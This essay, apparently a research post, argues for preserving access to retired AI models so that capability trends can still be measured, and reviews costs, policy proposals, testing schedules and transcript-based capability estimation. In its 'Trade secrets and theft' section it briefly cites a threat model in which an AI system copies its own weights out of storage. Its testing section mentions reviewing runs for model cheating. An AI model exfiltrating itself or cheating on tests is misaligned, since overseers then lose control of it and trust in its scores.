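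Storing weights is cheap compared with running them. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public grow roughly in line with the number of models. For example, a company that releases four models a year and retires each after one year serves four at a time. Keeping each for five years would mean serving 20 at a time, at five times the cost if every model costs the same to serve.

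That calculation is for models that are always available, but evaluators don't need constant access. If a company brought back each retired model for two weeks a year, 26 models of similar size could share the hardware needed to run one all year. Engineers would still have to keep all 26 working as the software around them changed, so the total cost would fall by a smaller proportion than the hardware cost. As far as I can tell, this would still meet most of the needs of trend measurement, since evaluators could save new tests for the next two-week period.

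#### Claude Opus 3

Anthropic has gone further for one model. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chat app and, by request, on the API. Anthropic said it intended to grant these requests liberally.

API access is more useful to evaluators than app access because they need to control the model's instructions and tools. With it, a research group could run a new test on Claude Opus 3, which dates from March 2024 and is 19 months older than Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest Claude model still generally available. Opus 3 could then serve as a bridging model between tests from its own time and new tests that are easy or moderately hard.

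Anthropic chose Opus 3 mainly for its character and its popularity with users and researchers, and it has not committed to doing the same for every model. OpenAI also brought back a popular model, GPT-4o, in August 2025 after users protested against its removal, as haggstrom recalls in *On model weight preservation*. An evaluator would choose models differently. GPT-4-0314, for example, strongly affects the slope of METR's trend, but few people would ask for it as a companion or writing partner.

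#### Dedicated capacity at OpenAI

OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to reserve dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. It lists no prices or eligible models and refers customers to its sales team. A large company whose product depends on an old model might find this worthwhile. Its usefulness to an evaluator would depend on whether OpenAI would rent the capacity for a week or two and whether the reserved model would run with the same settings and tools as the public one had.

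### Johnson and Obradovich's proposals

The best-known academic argument for continued access is a short article in *Nature Communications*, *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history and facilitate research* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2024). Johnson and Obradovich accept that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting outdated models, but want developers and policymakers to balance it against the value of preserving the technology and of research that compares versions.

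vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost* describes four ways of doing this that the article discusses:

- Developers could run an old model on request, with users paying for access and for monitoring against misuse.
- A public body or another third party could host old models from many developers and spread the costs.
- Developers could release the weights of old models.
- Lawmakers could make sure that developers don't face penalties for continuing to offer outdated models.

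The essay also describes the problem as serious, but it expresses doubt that any of these proposals will be carried out. Its objections and haggstrom's objection to keeping the weights at all apply to different proposals, so a problem that rules out one may not affect another.

#### Cost and demand

vale.rocks doubts that enough people would use a third-party host to pay for it. That may well be true of a service that keeps every model running. A host that loaded models only for scheduled tests would need far less hardware, and its main customers could be the organizations that already pay for evaluations. It would still need the developers' cooperation, because each model depends on its developer's software.

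Releasing the weights shifts the cost of running the models to users. According to the essay, ordinary computers may be unable to run them. This is less of a problem for an evaluation group, which can rent a server for a few days.

#### Weak safeguards

Older models often have weaker protections against misuse, and some repeat copyrighted text from their training data. A company that keeps offering them could face lawsuits or bad publicity, so Johnson and Obradovich want such companies to be protected from penalties. They also expect the price of access to discourage casual misuse.

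The danger of keeping an old model available depends on how much it adds to what people can already do. The open-weight Llama 3.3 70B matched the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on WeirdML, so access to that version would probably give an attacker little new capability. This argument doesn't apply to a recently retired frontier model, and the copyright problem would remain in either case. A developer could put its current classifiers in front of an old model, but blocked answers would then affect the scores, as they did for Claude Fable 5.

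#### Trade secrets and theft

A developer may not want to release old weights because competitors could learn from them. According to the essay, this concern lasts as long as the company's newer models still use the same techniques. It applies much less to hosting an old model, since users see only the model's answers.

Theft is a risk even if the developer never lets anyone use the model again. haggstrom imagines people discovering, some time after a model's release, that it can improve itself or help build biological weapons. The developer would need to shut it down quickly, and keeping the weights might be reckless because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should not have made an unconditional promise to keep weights.

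A reader replied that the developer could keep a dangerous model on a secure computer with no network connection, let safety researchers study it there, and delete it after a fixed time. This would reduce the risk but not remove it. For trend measurement, a simpler answer is for the developer to promise to keep its old models, with an exception for truly dangerous ones. Most of the models that evaluators want but can no longer use are old and weak by current standards, so the promise would be nearly as useful with this exception. If the developer deleted a dangerous model, its saved results would be the only evidence of what it could do.

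#### Unequal access

If access is expensive, only wealthy organizations will have it. The essay adds that a company could refuse an unwelcome applicant, such as a journalist investigating the model's faults. Lower prices for researchers would make access more affordable but wouldn't prevent such refusals. An independent host could decide who gets access without asking the developer each time, if its contract allowed this.

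A company could obey a law that required it to keep a retired model's documents, or even its weights, and still leave nobody able to run the model. To help with trend measurement, a law would have to specify who can test the model, for how long, and under what conditions.

#### Rebuilding a lost model

Some people have tried to build open equivalents of closed models. For example, the research group EleutherAI started GPT-Neo to replicate GPT-3. A replica can show roughly what a method was capable of, but it has different weights and makes different mistakes. Evaluators should therefore plot it under its own name and not treat its score as the original's.

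### Testing models before they shut down

An evaluator who can't rely on access to a model after its retirement has to finish testing before then, and testing takes longer than the task runs alone. METR first sets up access and tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to find a suitable harness and fix false failures. It then runs the model six times on each task, for roughly 1,000 runs in total. In theory these take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because of breakdowns. Afterward, people check suspicious runs for cheating and decide whether to change their scores.

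Only part of this work requires a running model, so a group that is short of time could save the complete runs and review them after the shutdown. However, the reviewers may then find a faulty task or a token limit that was too low, and the group could not repeat the runs. It would be better to review a small sample before the shutdown and leave a few days for repeats.

Six months' notice is ample for testing a single model, which takes one to two weeks, but companies often retire many at once. On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down seven chat and coding models from the GPT-5 family on July 23, and nine older text models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o4-mini, on October 23. A group testing one model at a time could have finished all 16 in 16 weeks, well before October, if each took a week. If each took two weeks, the group could have finished only six before the July shutdown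 and seven more before the October one, leaving three untested.

The group should therefore start with the models whose loss would do the most harm. These include the earliest and most recent record-setters, which have the most influence on a trend line, and models with middling scores on both an old test and the new one, which can link the two tests. Near-duplicates of a model it has already tested can wait.

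It also makes sense to run a new test before it is finished, as METR did with GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview. If a group gives a model 100 draft tasks shortly before the model is shut down, then later removes 20 and rewrites 15, it still has valid results on 65. If it had waited for the final version, it would have none. For the same reason, a group that is about to change its harness should run the old model in both the old harness and the new one.

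*Mizan* (2026), a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic and civic knowledge, shows why it is useful to be able to retest a model. Its charts showed that two published runs had scored near zero on one part of the test. One scored below chance, although the same model did well on another part. The researchers concluded that the test infrastructure had failed, withdrew both results and retested the models. They later improved the harness and reran every model on the leaderboard. If either of the two models had been shut down before it was retested, they could have removed its wrong score but not replaced it.

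### Open-weight models as permanent references

An evaluator can keep open-weight models available by downloading them. The evaluator can then run a small set of these models, chosen from different years and levels of ability, on every new test to link it to earlier ones. The evaluator should save each model's tokenizer, configuration and serving software along with its weights, since newer versions of the software may run the model differently.

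Downloaded files also need care. A librarian writing in Inside Higher Ed recommends applying the usual practices of digital preservation to AI, including open file formats, copies in different places and fixity checks. A fixity check calculates a short code from a file and compares it with the code from when the file was new. If the codes differ, the file has changed.

Reference models can also reveal changes in the test setup. Suppose a reference model scored 60% in 2026 and scores 54% in 2028 with the same weights and questions. If random variation can't explain the drop, something in the harness, software or hardware has probably changed. Adding six points to every other model's new score may not correct for this, because the change may affect some models more than others, as METR found when it switched harnesses.

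These references are most useful for keeping old and new tests on a common scale, where an evaluator can then place the saved scores of closed models. They can't replace the closed models in a record of the frontier because, as vale.rocks notes, open models represent only part of the field's development.

### Scores that remain meaningful

A saved score is useful only if later readers know exactly what it measured. *FAIR principles for AI models with a practical application*, a proposal for managing scientific models, recommends keeping a model's descriptive data discoverable even after the model is gone. The data for a benchmark result should include at least the exact model version, the test date, the versions of the test and harness, the settings, the number of attempts and any safeguard that replaced or blocked answers.

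Leaderboard maintainers need to record the model version with particular care, because if they record only an alias such as "latest", they may be unable to tell later which model they tested. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what AI providers disclose about changes after release, doesn't count such an alias as a version identifier.

*M-GATE* freezes the scores of models that are no longer available under a version label. Its researchers ran its grammar test three times at each model's default temperature, and the best and worst runs in a language typically differed by 22 percentage points in accuracy, about twice what they expected from the number of questions alone. A single run would therefore have been a poor permanent record of a model that could no longer be retested.

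M-GATE uses a temperature of 0 for its main results to make runs more alike, but Anthropic no longer accepts that setting for Claude 4.7 and later models. Evaluators who record old models at both temperature 0 and the default can compare the default results with those of the newer models.

Evaluators should also keep results they no longer consider the best available. When *Mizan* reran its leaderboard, the new runs replaced the old ones in the ranking, but the old ones stayed in the record. Comparing the two rounds showed how much scores varied from run to run. The two withdrawn results also remain visible, marked as invalid, so readers can see what went wrong.

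### What stored transcripts can add

A transcript records everything a model did in a test, including its visible reasoning, messages, tool use and the results. After a model is retired, evaluators can still use its transcripts to rescore answers, look for cheating and recalculate estimates. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* investigates using transcripts to estimate how a model would do on hard tasks from the way it solved easy ones.

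#### How the method works

The study covers science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. It divides models into six-month periods and uses the models from one period as references to predict the abilities of models from the next. The main results cover 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026.

To imitate a saturated benchmark, the researchers call a question easy if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. They measure each model's true capability on all the other questions. The prediction method gets only transcripts of correct answers to up to 100 easy questions, so it can't rely on counting mistakes.

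The most successful method uses another AI model as a judge. The judge reads a task and two correct transcripts from different models, then decides which model is more capable. It makes each comparison in both orders, because judges can favor whichever answer comes first. The researchers turn its choices into a number:

ℓ = ln((w + 1) / (n − w + 1))

Here n is the number of comparisons between two models and w is the number in which the judge preferred the first. If it preferred each equally often, ℓ is zero. By comparing reference models with one another, the researchers learn how strongly the judge's preferences reflect real differences in capability. They call this sensitivity k. The estimate for a new model is then

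estimated capability = reference model's capability + ℓ / k

Suppose the judge prefers a new model to a reference model in 74 of 98 comparisons. Then ℓ is ln(75 / 25), or about 1.1. If k is also 1.1, the new model is about one unit more capable than the reference. The researchers combine such estimates across reference models and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks where the judge is more reliable.

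#### How accurate it is

The study compares this method with a baseline that assigns every new model the average capability of the reference models. The table shows the mean squared error of each, where lower is better.

| Field | Baseline | Judge comparing transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

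An error of 0.26 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.5 units, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. Three other methods had larger errors: 1.01 for asking a judge to rate one transcript at a time, 1.01 for a numerical summary of each transcript's text, and 0.86 for simple features such as length and the number of tool calls. Only the comparison method clearly beat the baseline overall on the study's main statistical test, which also accounts for how certain each prediction is. The method's advantage was clear in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

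The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress from one period to the next. On the study's overall coding capability scale, the average model from late 2025 was about 1.2 units above the average from early 2025. A baseline that assumed some improvement would have been more accurate, so the fivefold reduction in error probably overstates the value of the transcripts.

The judge also sometimes prefers an answer for questionable reasons. When two models correctly answered a question about quantum mechanics, the judge preferred the stronger model's answer, whichever came first, because it included a derivation. The judge missed a mistake in that derivation. More transcripts don't always correct this kind of bias. In mathematics for early 2026, the predictions got worse as the researchers added questions.

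#### What to save

The study compared the error with and without different parts of the transcripts. Removing the models' reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Removing the tool calls and their results raised it from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding. Removing the models' ordinary messages had no significant effect in any field. An archive that keeps only final answers would therefore lose much of the useful information.

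This is a problem for closed models, whose developers often hide the reasoning. The researchers tested the method on coding transcripts from six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the reasoning removed. It still beat the baseline for all six, so transcripts without reasoning are worth keeping.

Coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted capability in mathematics and science about as well as transcripts from those fields did, but mathematics and science transcripts predicted capability in coding and cybersecurity poorly. An evaluator who can save only a few long test runs from a model before it is shut down might start with coding and cybersecurity tasks.

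#### The failure with reasoning models

The method did badly when reasoning models first appeared among the targets. When it used references from late 2024 to predict mathematical ability in early 2025, its error was 0.24 for the three models without reasoning and 6.20 for the five with it. It underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37, so the extra text was just part of the problem.

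Some of the simpler methods did even worse. The one based on features such as length had an error of 578 in mathematics for that period. Across all the periods studied in science and mathematics, the comparison method did not beat the baseline in four of ten cases. Its good results for late 2025 and early 2026 may therefore depend on the new models having worked much like the old ones.

In the main results, the error did not grow as new models moved further ahead of the strongest reference model. The method seems to handle models that are better at the same kind of work, but not models that work in a new way.

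#### Using the method for retired models

The study predicts newer models' performance from older models, but an evaluator studying a retired model needs to do the reverse. They might have the retired model's transcripts from an old test and want to know how it would have done on a new one. They could give current models both tests and have a judge compare those models' transcripts from the old test with the retired model's. The evaluator could then place the retired model on the new test's scale without running it again.

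Transcripts would be most useful for retired models that scored close to 100% on the old test, where linking by scores is weakest. For a retired model with a middling score, they could be used to check the linked estimate.

The evaluator would need to run the current models on the old test in its original harness, since the judge might otherwise score a difference in format or tools as a difference in ability. The evaluator would also need to compare similar kinds of models where possible, because a judge calibrated on reasoning models might be inaccurate for a model from before September 2024. The size and direction of that error are unknown. The study's collection includes transcripts from 2023 to 2026, so researchers could test backward prediction by using its 2025 models to estimate the capabilities of its 2024 models.
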